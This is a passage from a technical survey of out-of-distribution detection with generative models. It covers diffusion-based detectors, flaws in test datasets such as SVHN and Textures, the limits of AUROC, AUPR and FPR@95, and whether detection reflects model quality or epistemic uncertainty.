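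The third remedy inserts bottlenecks that reduce the signal inside the network to a fifth of its width. Elflein and colleagues report gains of 15% to 20% on natural OOD images for CIFAR-10, but the individual scores in their appendix do not support this. The average relative change in those scores is −1.8% for CD, +2.1% for SSM and −0.7% for VERA. The same calculation reproduces their figure for CD on classifier features, and the paper does not explain the difference for bottlenecks. On constant images, CD rises from 58.8 to 79.7 in the appendix, but VERA does not improve. The evidence for bottlenecks in EBMs is therefore much weaker than the evidence for classifier features.

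### Diffusion models as detectors

Diffusion models are close relatives of the later EBMs. A formula known as Tweedie's connects the gradient of the log-density, which they learn, to removing noise. If x̃ is an image x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, the best estimate of the original is

E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

Here E[x | x̃] is an average, not an energy, and p_σ is the density of noisy images. The size of the network's correction is therefore σ² times the size of the gradient, on which Grathwohl and colleagues base their gradient score.

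Detectors can use the denoising process without computing a likelihood. In *Denoising Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Graham and colleagues add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. The model can restore almost any image if very little noise is added, but with a great deal of noise it generates a new picture even for a familiar input. They therefore reconstruct the image from a range of noise levels and combine the errors.

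*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu et al., 2023) presents a detector that hides part of the image instead. The model fills the gap with content that would fit its training data, and the detector compares the filled image with the original over several attempts. A model trained on faces should put facial features into the gaps of an unfamiliar picture, so the filled image would differ greatly from the original.

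In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng and colleagues (2024) detect OOD images without reconstructing them. They follow the smooth path along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise and measure how quickly the path changes and how much it bends. They then learn which values are normal for the ID images. The diffusion model does not have to be trained on those images, so one model can serve several detection tasks.

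Constant images are naturally hard for the first two methods to detect. Averaging the 1,024 values in each colour channel reduces independent noise by a factor of 32, so a network that only smooths flat areas could recover a single colour almost perfectly. The obvious way to fill a gap in a flat colour is with the same colour. The error would then be small for both methods, and they would classify the image as in-distribution, unless the model added detail from its training photographs.

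The detector's results also depend on how it measures the difference. Graham and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a network trained to classify photographs. Graham and colleagues combine it with the plain pixel error. Both detectors therefore rely partly on information about image content learned from labelled images outside the diffusion model's training set. Elflein and colleagues' results suggest that such features can affect detection more than the generative model does, so a fair test of a diffusion detector would also report its score without these features and the score of the features alone.

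## Checks on the test datasets and on AUROC

The researchers who tested new scores and models accepted the test images and AUROC without checking them. But a detector's result also depends on which images represent out-of-distribution data and on what AUROC measures. Several groups have checked both. Most worked with classifiers, but much of what they found also applies to generative models.

### The two splits of SVHN

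SVHN has a training split of 73,257 images, a test split of 26,032, and a rarely used extra set of 531,131 simpler images. The OOD images for a CIFAR-10 model often come from the test split. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), for example, uses all 26,032 test images.

The two splits should be random samples from the same source, but Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that they are not. They compared sets of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which researchers normally use to rate generated images. To compute it, one passes both sets through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the activations in its next-to-last layer. One then fits a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to each set of activations and calculates

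d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The distance is zero if the two Gaussians are identical. Two finite samples from the same source still differ slightly by chance, so Xiao and colleagues also measured that difference. Each sample contained 10,000 images, and they repeated the comparison with five random draws.

| Samples compared | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN after remixing |
|---|---|---|---|
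| Training and training | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Training and test | 16.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

A CIFAR-10 test sample is as close to the training data as another training sample is, while an SVHN test sample is five times as far away.

The mismatch hardly affects classifiers, whose loss was similar on the original and remixed data, but it affects likelihoods. Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a VAE on the SVHN training split, and both gave the test images a lower BPD than the training images. Normally, training images have the slightly lower BPD. The researchers suspect that the test split covers only part of what the training split covers, with a larger share of easy images.

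They did not test models trained on CIFAR-10, but Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow models trained on SVHN and on CIFAR-10 rank images almost identically by likelihood. A CIFAR-10 model therefore probably also assigns higher likelihoods to the SVHN test split than to the training split. If so, using the test split as OOD data makes likelihood look like a somewhat worse detector than using the training split would. The difference between the splits can't explain why likelihood fails as a detector, because the likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is so large.

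The mismatch could matter more when SVHN is the ID dataset. Its test images then get unusually high likelihoods, which raises the AUROC of plain likelihood. A typicality test would do worse, because it could reject ordinary house numbers as too likely.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SVHN-Remix, merges the two official splits, shuffles the images and divides them again. The new splits have the same sizes and the same number of images of each digit as the old ones. The last column of the table shows that this removes the mismatch.

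SVHN results can also depend on the brightness of the images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports AUROCs for CIFAR-10 models on brightened and darkened copies of SVHN. A likelihood ratio whose second model was trained on blurred images had an AUROC of 0.947 at normal brightness, 0.995 at a fifth of that brightness and 0.312 at 1.8 times. The AUROC of the paper's own method varied less, from 0.807 to 0.965. A detector's score on the standard SVHN images therefore doesn't measure how well it detects house numbers in general.

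### Shrinking and contamination in Textures

Suppose we shrink a Textures photograph from 320 × 320 pixels to 32 × 32 by averaging each 10 × 10 block into one pixel. Smooth stripes that repeat every 80 pixels keep about 97% of their contrast, those that repeat every 20 pixels keep 64%, and those that repeat every 10 pixels vanish into a flat colour. If we instead keep one pixel from each block without averaging, fine stripes can turn into coarse ones that were not in the photograph.

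Resizing makes fine textures smoother, and smoother images tend to get higher likelihoods. Cropping doesn't smooth them, so the choice between resizing and cropping can change the same model's AUROC on Textures.

A separate problem is that some OOD images may show objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for such objects in test sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. They inspected 400 random images from each set and left out the unclear ones. In Textures, 25.6% of the images showed an ImageNet-1K object. The figure was 59.5% for Places, a set of scene photographs, and 2.5% for a set of plant photographs.

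Some Textures categories coincide with ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed" with honeycomb and "cobwebbed" with spider web. Others overlap by accident, since many photographs in "striped" show zebras. This contamination may account for part of a result from Li and colleagues, who found that several uncertainty scores from ImageNet classifiers did no better than chance on "striped". They took this as evidence that classifiers are confident about OOD images, but a classifier that confidently recognises a zebra is correct.

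Contamination also limits the AUROC a detector can reach. If a detector ranked every truly unfamiliar Textures image correctly but could not tell the other 25.6% from ID images, its AUROC would be 0.744 + 0.256/2 = 0.872. Better detectors can lose more from contamination than weaker ones, because they recognise more of the familiar objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the share of OOD images that detectors wrongly accepted fell by more than half in some cases.

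These percentages do not apply to CIFAR-10, which has no class for zebras, honeycombs or cobwebs. Some Textures photographs may show a bird's feathers or a cat's fur, but the share of images that overlap with CIFAR-10 classes is probably much lower. TinyImageNet is a more serious concern for CIFAR-10 models because it includes several breeds of dog and cat.

Whether such images count as errors depends on the definition of OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD if it contains no object from the training classes. If OOD instead means "from a different source", as it usually does in tests of generative models, a TinyImageNet photograph of a dog is correctly labelled OOD. But a low AUROC on TinyImageNet would then be little evidence of whether the model detects unfamiliar subjects.

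Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that only manual checking can produce a clean and challenging test set. Their set, NINCO, has 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists NINCO among its datasets, along with ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set. In object detection, *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) also calls for removing OOD images that contain known classes. All of these checks concern models trained on large photographs and leave the usual CIFAR-10 test sets unchanged.

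### Rules that need no trained model

In a constant image, the variance within each colour channel is zero. Real photographs always vary at least a little. A detector that uses this variance as its score therefore gets an AUROC of 1.0 on constant images, without any training on CIFAR-10.

A failure on constant images is thus much more informative than a success. If a model ranks flat colours above photographs, it fails where a one-line rule succeeds, so its score can't be a reliable general measure of familiarity. But a model that passes may have learned a lot about CIFAR-10 or may just respond to variance. The compression-corrected likelihood, for example, gets its AUROC of 1.000 mostly from the compressor.

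Bitterwolf and colleagues propose 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images. They report the number of tests a detector fails separately and leave these images out of the average. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's images while also accepting 95% of ID images, and a strong detector should fail none of the tests.

Many detectors that did well on natural photographs failed several of these tests. One combined a ConvNext classifier with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes. It accepted only 2.8% of the images in the general single-colour test, but it accepted every black, white and grey image. A test with random colours would almost never reveal this, since only one in 16.8 million colours is pure black. Yet a covered or broken camera is quite likely to produce black images.

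Noise is also easy to detect without a model. In uniform noise on the 0–255 scale, neighbouring values differ by 85 levels on average. An image has 5,952 pairs of neighbouring values, so the average difference within a single noise image will be very close to 85, far above that of ordinary photographs. A model may therefore detect noise even if it has learned very little, though failing to detect it would be a serious fault.

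We can combine the two rules into one detector, which flags an image if its variance is zero or if its neighbouring values differ by more than 70 levels on average. It would get an AUROC of 1.0 on constant images and on noise. It would give nearly all other images the same score, and so get about 0.5 on SVHN, Textures and interpolated images. Its average over these five datasets, which are the ones in the 2019 table, would be 0.70, higher than the EBM's 0.62, although it uses no information about CIFAR-10 except that its images are photographs.

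SVHN requires a slightly better rule, which is to treat images with smaller PNG files as more likely to be OOD. With the file sizes that Serrà and colleagues measured at the maximum compression setting, this rule gives an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.63 for the 2019 EBM, 0.67 for JEM and 0.82 for CDRL.

The same rule would get 0.0 on noise, and it requires knowing in advance that the OOD images are simpler, so it is no use as a general detector. It is still a useful baseline. Unless a model clearly beats 0.923 on SVHN, its score there could come entirely from flagging simpler images as OOD. The rule gets only 0.517 on CIFAR-100, so a high score there is better evidence that a model has learned something beyond file size.

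Another useful check is to run the detector on data with no real anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) does this for agents that learn by trial and error, including in a simulated moon landing. The benchmark labels the later part of undisturbed landings as anomalous. One detector still got an AUROC of 0.812, evidently because its score drifts as a landing proceeds. When the benchmark compared scores from the same moment in normal and disturbed runs, this detector averaged only 0.539 across all tasks. For images, the equivalent check compares two sets of ID photographs, as Serrà and colleagues did when they scored unseen CIFAR-10 images against training images.

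### Thresholds

A detector with a high AUROC can still work badly at the threshold used in practice. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates this with two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which it calls ODIN and SNGP after the methods that produce the OOD scores.

Even with an AUROC of 0.899 on SVHN, ODIN misses 51% of SVHN images at the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of CIFAR-10 images. SNGP, with an AUROC of 0.991, misses only 5% at the same false-positive rate.

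Choosing a separate threshold for each OOD dataset also makes results look better than they would be in use. With such thresholds, ODIN wrongly flags 4.7% of CIFAR-10 images in the TinyImageNet test and 18.5% in the SVHN test. A deployed detector has one threshold, so it would have a single error rate on CIFAR-10 images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold from ID data or a separate OOD validation set and using it for every test dataset.

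They also object that AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the scores of ID and OOD images are. Two detectors can both score 1.0 even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups and the other a very narrow one. A small change in the threshold would affect the second detector much more. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false positive and false negative rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Lower values are better.

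However, the AUTC depends on the units of the score, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Energies and log-likelihoods do not run from 0 to 1, so we would have to rescale them. Different rescalings would give different AUTCs, even though the detector could make the same decisions. For generative models, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' advice about using a single threshold is more useful than the AUTC.

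### Rare OOD inputs

AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a detector catches 80% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs, and 1 input in 1,000 is OOD. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are OOD and the detector catches 800 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which makes 49,950 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

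800 / (800 + 49,950) ≈ 1.6%

The same detector's alarms would be correct 94% of the time if half the inputs were OOD, and 64% of the time if 1 in 10 were.

The detector in this example could have a very good AUROC. If in-distribution and OOD scores are both Gaussian with the same spread, catching 80% of OOD inputs while flagging 5% of in-distribution inputs implies an AUROC of 0.96. But if 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, raising the threshold until half of the alarms are correct would leave the detector catching only about 12% of OOD inputs.

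AUROC doesn't show this because it weights all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100% equally. Even if our detector caught every OOD input, its false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 0.1% for at least half of its alarms to be correct. That range is a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so it can add at most 0.001 to the area.

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead when the two classes have different base rates. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) calls AUROC optimistic and recommends the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the share of alarms that are correct.

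But AUPR depends on the share of OOD images in the test, which rarely matches the share in deployment. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, for example, uses one OOD image for every five ID images in its tests, so a random score gets an AUPR of about 0.17. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the 26,032 images in the SVHN test split, the same score would get 0.72. AUPRs from tests with different proportions are therefore not comparable.

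McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that AUPR is better whenever one class is rare. They rewrite both metrics in terms of the false-alarm rate. With OOD as the positive class and higher scores meaning more OOD, the formulas are

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPR = 1 − P(ID) · average of [FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

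Both averages use the scores of OOD inputs as the thresholds t. FPR(t) is the share of ID inputs that score above t, and P(score > t) is the share of all inputs that do.

AUPR gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking because it divides by P(score > t). AUROC improves by the same amount whichever wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking we correct. McDermott and colleagues argue that the better metric therefore depends on which mistakes do more harm, not on how rare the positive class is. AUPR has an advantage when false alarms are more harmful, since mistakes at the top then matter most, but not when missed cases are, however rare they may be. In the calculation above, most alarms would still be false whichever metric we used to choose the detector.

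### Conflicting measures and the case for AUROC

Many papers also report a result at one fixed threshold, usually the false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95). FPR@95 can rank detectors differently from AUROC, and researchers use the name for two different quantities. Some set the threshold to flag 95% of OOD images and report the share of ID images wrongly flagged. Others set it to accept 95% of ID images and report the share of OOD images wrongly accepted.

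An imaginary detector A ranks 90% of the OOD images correctly below all ID images, but ranks the other 10% above all ID images. This could happen if a tenth of the OOD images were flat colours. A second imaginary detector, B, gives ID and OOD images scores that follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread.

| Detector | AUROC | ID images flagged when 95% of OOD images are caught | OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted |
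|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100% | 10% |
| B | 0.85 | 57% | 57% |

A does better than B on AUROC and on the second version of FPR@95, but worse on the first. A would be useless if we had to catch 95% of OOD images, but clearly better than B if we could tolerate only 5% false alarms.

The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID images as positive, so it uses the second version. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), which adapts OpenOOD to medical images, treats OOD images as positive but still defines FPR@95 at the threshold that classifies 95% of ID data correctly. Taken literally, this definition would give every detector a false positive rate of 5%. The intended metric is presumably the share of OOD images accepted as ID, as in *OpenOOD*.

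AUROC avoids this confusion because it stays the same if we swap the positive class and reverse the scores. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) recommends it for this reason, and because it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the share of anomalies in the test set. These properties help when comparing generative models, whose energies and log-likelihoods have no common scale. McDermott and colleagues add that if we don't know how people will use a detector, we have no reason to count some ranking mistakes as worse than others.

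AUROC is therefore a reasonable way to compare how well two scores rank the same images. It can't show whether a detector is ready for use, because that depends on the chosen threshold, how common OOD inputs are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Recent benchmarks mostly keep AUROC and add other measures. OpenMIBOOD uses AUROC as the main metric and also reports FPR@95, AUPR and the F1 score. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) includes the share of OOD inputs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is the figure we needed in our rare-event example. *OOD-RL-Bench* also reports errors at a working threshold and how long the detector takes to raise an alarm.

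### Alternatives to the unweighted average

An unweighted average depends on which datasets it includes, so researchers can instead report the worst result, or separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD data. OpenOOD sorts its test sets into near and far groups, and *FindMeIfYouCan* adds a third group, "farther".

The next table gives these summaries for published AUROCs of EBMs on SVHN, Textures, CIFAR-100 and CelebA. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD, and the other three count as far-OOD.

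| Model | Average of all four | Worst result | Near-OOD | Far-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 EBM | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| DRL | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| CLEL | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| MPDR-S | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| MPDR-R | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| CDRL | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

CDRL ranks first on near-OOD data but fourth on far-OOD data. DRL beats the 2019 EBM on average, but its worst result is lower than the EBM's. Separate near-OOD and far-OOD averages are more informative than the overall average, although the far-OOD average still combines very different results, such as DRL's 0.88 on SVHN and 0.45 on Textures.

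Reporting the worst result keeps an easy dataset from making up for a failure, which suits applications where any kind of OOD input might appear. In the 2019 table, the worst result would be 0.0 for PixelCNN++ and Glow and 0.30 for the EBM, so no model would seem better than chance. It still depends on which datasets are tested, because adding one can lower it but never raise it. Zhang and colleagues' proof implies that a long enough list of datasets would always include a distribution on which the detector did no better than chance, so the worst result is meaningful only for a stated range of OOD inputs.

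Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every OOD class along with the average. Readers can then check the results for the kinds of input that matter in their application. The detector with the best average result in their tests still accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which it often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of photographs of doughnuts.

None of these summaries prevents researchers from tuning a detector to the test datasets. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, address this with a test that uses three datasets at a time. They train the detector on ID images, set its threshold or other parameters using one OOD dataset, and test it on another. They repeat this for every suitable combination and average the accuracy, which they measure on equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

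The results were much worse than in the usual test. A classifier trained to separate ID images from one OOD dataset was almost perfect on new images from the same two sources, but its accuracy fell to 68% on images from a third source. PixelCNN++'s likelihood did worse than chance in some settings. On average, measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training images worked better than two more elaborate methods, thresholding a classifier's confidence and using an ensemble of five networks. No method reached an average accuracy of 80%.

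*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports similar overfitting with SVHN. Some classifiers trained with SVHN as the example of OOD data detected SVHN perfectly but did not consistently improve on other datasets. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) uses a version of Shafaei and colleagues' procedure, tuning on one OOD dataset and averaging the results on the others.

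This procedure detects tuning within an experiment, but not the influence of earlier results on the design of a method. Serrà and colleagues designed their correction around the known failure on simple images, so SVHN would not have been an unseen dataset for them even if they had kept it out of the tuning. A stricter test would use OOD images that nobody had examined before fixing the model, the score and the threshold.

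## Does a higher detection score mean a better or more self-aware model?

Nalisnick and colleagues titled their 2018 paper "Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" Their experiments tested whether a model gives images from another dataset a lower likelihood than images like its training data, which is a narrower question. "Knowing what they don't know" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of test.

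| Meaning | What the model or its score must do | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Score unfamiliar images below familiar ones | AUROC on chosen OOD datasets |
| Calibration | Give the probability that an image is unfamiliar | Of the images given 20%, about 20% should be unfamiliar |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Be less certain where training data were thin | Add data there and see whether the uncertainty falls |
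| Reliability of outputs | Flag generated images that are likely to be faulty | Discard the flagged images and measure the quality of the rest |

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks OOD inputs against in-distribution ones, and only on the OOD datasets that researchers include. A high AUROC does not give the probability that a particular input is OOD, which also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

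A low density ranking is easy to confuse with scarce training data, because scarcity was part of the original reason for rejecting low-density images. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the intuition that a classifier has probably been trained on too few examples in such regions to be reliable. But a model can also give high density to images unlike any in its training data, as their Glow did with the grey square. Conversely, an unusual frog in the CIFAR-10 test set may come from a part of the distribution that the training images barely cover. A model with good epistemic uncertainty should assign high uncertainty to this frog, yet ranking it below an OOD image lowers AUROC.

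### Detection and model quality

Du and Mordatch report that their OOD metric correlated well with training progress in energy-based models, but they give the claim only one sentence and no numbers. They also suggest that detection can serve as a proxy for log-likelihood, which would be useful for models whose partition function can't be computed.

A correlation within a training run is weak evidence of how finished models compare. An untrained network is bad at both generating and recognising images, so most things that training improves will correlate with one another. This correlation also doesn't hold for every kind of model, since Glow's likelihood gap in favour of SVHN stayed roughly constant throughout training.

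Among EBMs that came after Du and Mordatch's, the link between image quality and detection is weak. Five of the models compared earlier in this report have both an FID and undisputed AUROCs. Across these five, the rank correlation between image quality and AUROC is 0.10 on SVHN and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, which is indistinguishable from no correlation with so few models. Du and Mordatch's own comparison of image quality is limited evidence for a link. Their EBM has a better FID than PixelCNN (40.6 against 65.9, lower is better), but this PixelCNN is an earlier model than the PixelCNN++ in their detection table, and the comparison has no FID for Glow.

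Li and colleagues tested the relationship directly. They passed ImageNet photographs through a ResNet-50 classifier and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the resulting features, with one Gaussian per class. Each Gaussian had the mean of its class, and all of them shared a covariance matrix Σ estimated from the training data. In such a model, the likelihood of an image depends mainly on its squared distance from the nearest class mean μ:

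d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Li and colleagues then gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The likelihood of new ImageNet features fell, while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

A worse fit can improve detection. Suppose feature A has a variance of 1 within each class and feature B has a variance of 0.01. Under the fitted covariance, an OOD image 3 units from its nearest class mean along A and a familiar image 0.3 units away along B both have d² = 9. With the identity matrix instead, d² is 9 for the OOD image and 0.09 for the familiar one, so the worse model separates them.

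But for an OOD image that is 0.5 units away along B, the fitted model gives d² = 25, far above the familiar average of 2. The identity matrix gives only 0.25, below the familiar average of 1.01, so the worse model would accept the image. Which covariance detects better therefore depends on the OOD images.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. They used information about the OOD data to keep only the feature directions that best separated it from ImageNet, which raised the AUROC of this distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, keeping the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, harder to detect. Likewise, the gain on ImageNet-OOD from a poorer density model may not carry over to other datasets.

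Li and colleagues trained several sizes of RealNVP, a flow that preceded Glow, on the pixels of CelebA faces and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The models that gave new faces the lowest likelihoods were poor detectors. Detection improved as those likelihoods rose, but eventually worsened. This pattern is compatible with Du and Mordatch's claim, since their EBMs may have been in the range where fit and detection improve together. Schirrmeister and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch between fit and detection. Their fully connected Glow was a worse density model than the convolutional version but a better detector.

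Even a perfect fit can hurt detection if it captures distinctions that don't matter for the task. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs, half show cats, and breeds within each species are equally common, a model of breed frequencies gives each dog breed a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. If the model wrongly gave some other animal a probability of 1/1,000, that animal would rank above all the dogs and below all the cats, for an AUROC of 0.5. A cruder model that only distinguished dogs from cats would give each species a probability of about 1/2 and rank the other animal below both.

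Li and colleagues' last experiment used a Diffusion Transformer (DiT) trained on ImageNet to generate 256 × 256 images. The detection score was the model's diffusion loss, which measures how well the network removes noise and approximates the usual bound on the log-likelihood. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. Some Textures photographs show ImageNet objects, but this contamination would lower an otherwise perfect detector's AUROC by only about 0.13.

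The researchers added noise to Textures photographs, up to step 147 of 249, and had DiT restore them. DiT often restored the photographs accurately, although it had never trained on them. Accurate restoration means a low loss, so the detector treats the photographs as familiar. The same ability would be a strength in a tool for repairing damaged pictures. The experiment shows that a capable image generator can be a poor detector, but because it has only one DiT model, it doesn't show that detection gets worse as diffusion models improve.

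### Epistemic uncertainty and the amount of data

Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much plausible models disagree. Bayesian methods treat a network's weights as uncertain and use the training data to work out how plausible each setting is. The result is a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior. Li and colleagues give the standard breakdown of a classifier's uncertainty:

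H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + I(label; weights)

H is entropy, and both averages are over the posterior. The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the correct weights. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two equally plausible models give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with "dog" as the only alternative. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both models gave "cat" a probability of 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric.

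Nalisnick and colleagues' average over five Glow models, which left SVHN more likely than CIFAR-10, does not measure this disagreement. For any image x,

max log pᵢ(x) − log 5 ≤ log[average of pᵢ(x)] ≤ max log pᵢ(x)

The log of the five models' average likelihood is always within 2.3 bits of the highest of their log-likelihoods, whereas the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 3,300 bits. One model that assigns a very high likelihood to house numbers is therefore enough to keep the average high, whatever the other four assign. So the failure of the averaged likelihood is weak evidence against using epistemic uncertainty for detection. WAIC does use the variance between models, but its results on SVHN conflict.

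Measuring disagreement between models can also miss an error they all share. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow models trained on different datasets ranked images almost identically, so five copies trained on the same dataset may well give house numbers similarly high likelihoods. There is some evidence for Bayesian models, though. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 paper by Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato in which a Bayesian VAE gave more informative likelihoods for OOD detection than ordinary VAEs.

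Li and colleagues object that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection. With unlimited training data, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but OOD inputs still exist. The absence of epistemic uncertainty therefore doesn't show that an input is in-distribution.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet supplies the features, and only the final layer is Bayesian. Its posterior comes from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the most plausible weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, until the classifier did little better than one with fixed weights.

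The theoretical argument assumes that the training data eventually determine every weight. Bayesian linear regression shows why this matters, because its uncertainty has an exact formula. Take two uncorrelated features whose average squares in the training data are v₁ and v₂. If the noise and the prior on each weight both have a variance of 1, the epistemic variance of the prediction for an input (a, b) after n training examples is

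a² / (1 + n·v₁) + b² / (1 + n·v₂)

If the second feature is always zero in training, then v₂ = 0 and the second term stays at b² no matter how large n becomes. More training data of this kind therefore won't remove the model's uncertainty about an input where that feature is nonzero.

If the second feature varies even slightly, the uncertainty vanishes, as Li and colleagues say. The next table uses v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.01. The familiar input is (1, 0.1). The unfamiliar input is (0, 10), which is 100 standard deviations from the training average in the second feature.

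| Training examples | Variance, unfamiliar input | Variance, familiar input |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |

Both variances shrink by a factor of about 100, so the unfamiliar input remains about 5,000 times as uncertain as the familiar one. A threshold chosen with 10,000 examples, such as 0.1, would miss the unfamiliar input with a million examples. But the AUROC would stay the same, because the unfamiliar input still ranks as more uncertain than the familiar one.

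The classifier's decline may therefore have a different cause. Li and colleagues plotted the largest class probability, which reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. As the epistemic part shrinks, the aleatoric part increasingly determines the ranking. Their experiment is good evidence that a classifier's confidence can become a worse detector with more data, but it does not test the epistemic part alone.

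A more basic reply is that epistemic uncertainty measures a lack of knowledge, not where an input came from. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) describe it as uncertainty that should shrink with more data or with a model better suited to the process that produced the data. Someone who has tossed a coin a million times has almost no epistemic uncertainty about its bias, but a toss of another coin still comes from a different source. Li and colleagues' argument shows that epistemic uncertainty can't define what is OOD, but it doesn't settle how well such uncertainty measures what a model could still learn.

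### Uncertainty about generated images

Recent work on diffusion models estimates uncertainty more directly, but mostly for images the models generate themselves. Jazbec and colleagues apply a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a trained diffusion model. They generate an image from random noise, then draw five other plausible settings of the weights and use each to generate another image from the same noise. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, converts the images into feature vectors. If the vectors vary widely, they treat the original image as uncertain.

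To check this measure, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images of ImageNet classes, discarded the 2,000 most uncertain and compared the rest with real photographs. The table shows the results for the UViT model. Precision is the percentage of generated images that lie close to real ones in a feature space, and recall is the percentage of real images that lie close to generated ones.

| How they chose the 2,000 images to discard | FID | Precision | Recall |
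|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Jazbec and colleagues' uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |

BayesDiff, from 2024, also uses a last-layer Laplace approximation, but it measures uncertainty in pixels. The images with the highest uncertainty scores mostly had cluttered backgrounds, and those with the lowest mostly had plain ones. Jazbec and colleagues' measure showed the same pattern when they computed it from pixels instead of CLIP features. Likelihoods similarly tend to be higher for simple images, and there too, using features from a network trained on other data made a large difference.

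The realism score measures how close a generated image is to real images in the Inception classifier's feature space, and does not involve uncertainty. It has the highest precision in the table, but this comparison favours it because precision also measures closeness to real images. Its lower recall shows that it discards more of the variety.

An image can have low uncertainty and still be bad. If every plausible setting of the weights produces a hand with six fingers, the images will agree and the measured uncertainty will be low. The extra computation is a smaller problem. Generating the five extra images takes 250 runs of the network, on top of the 50 for the original. For another model, ADM, a version with only 25 additional runs still lowered the FID from 11.31 to 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the full method.

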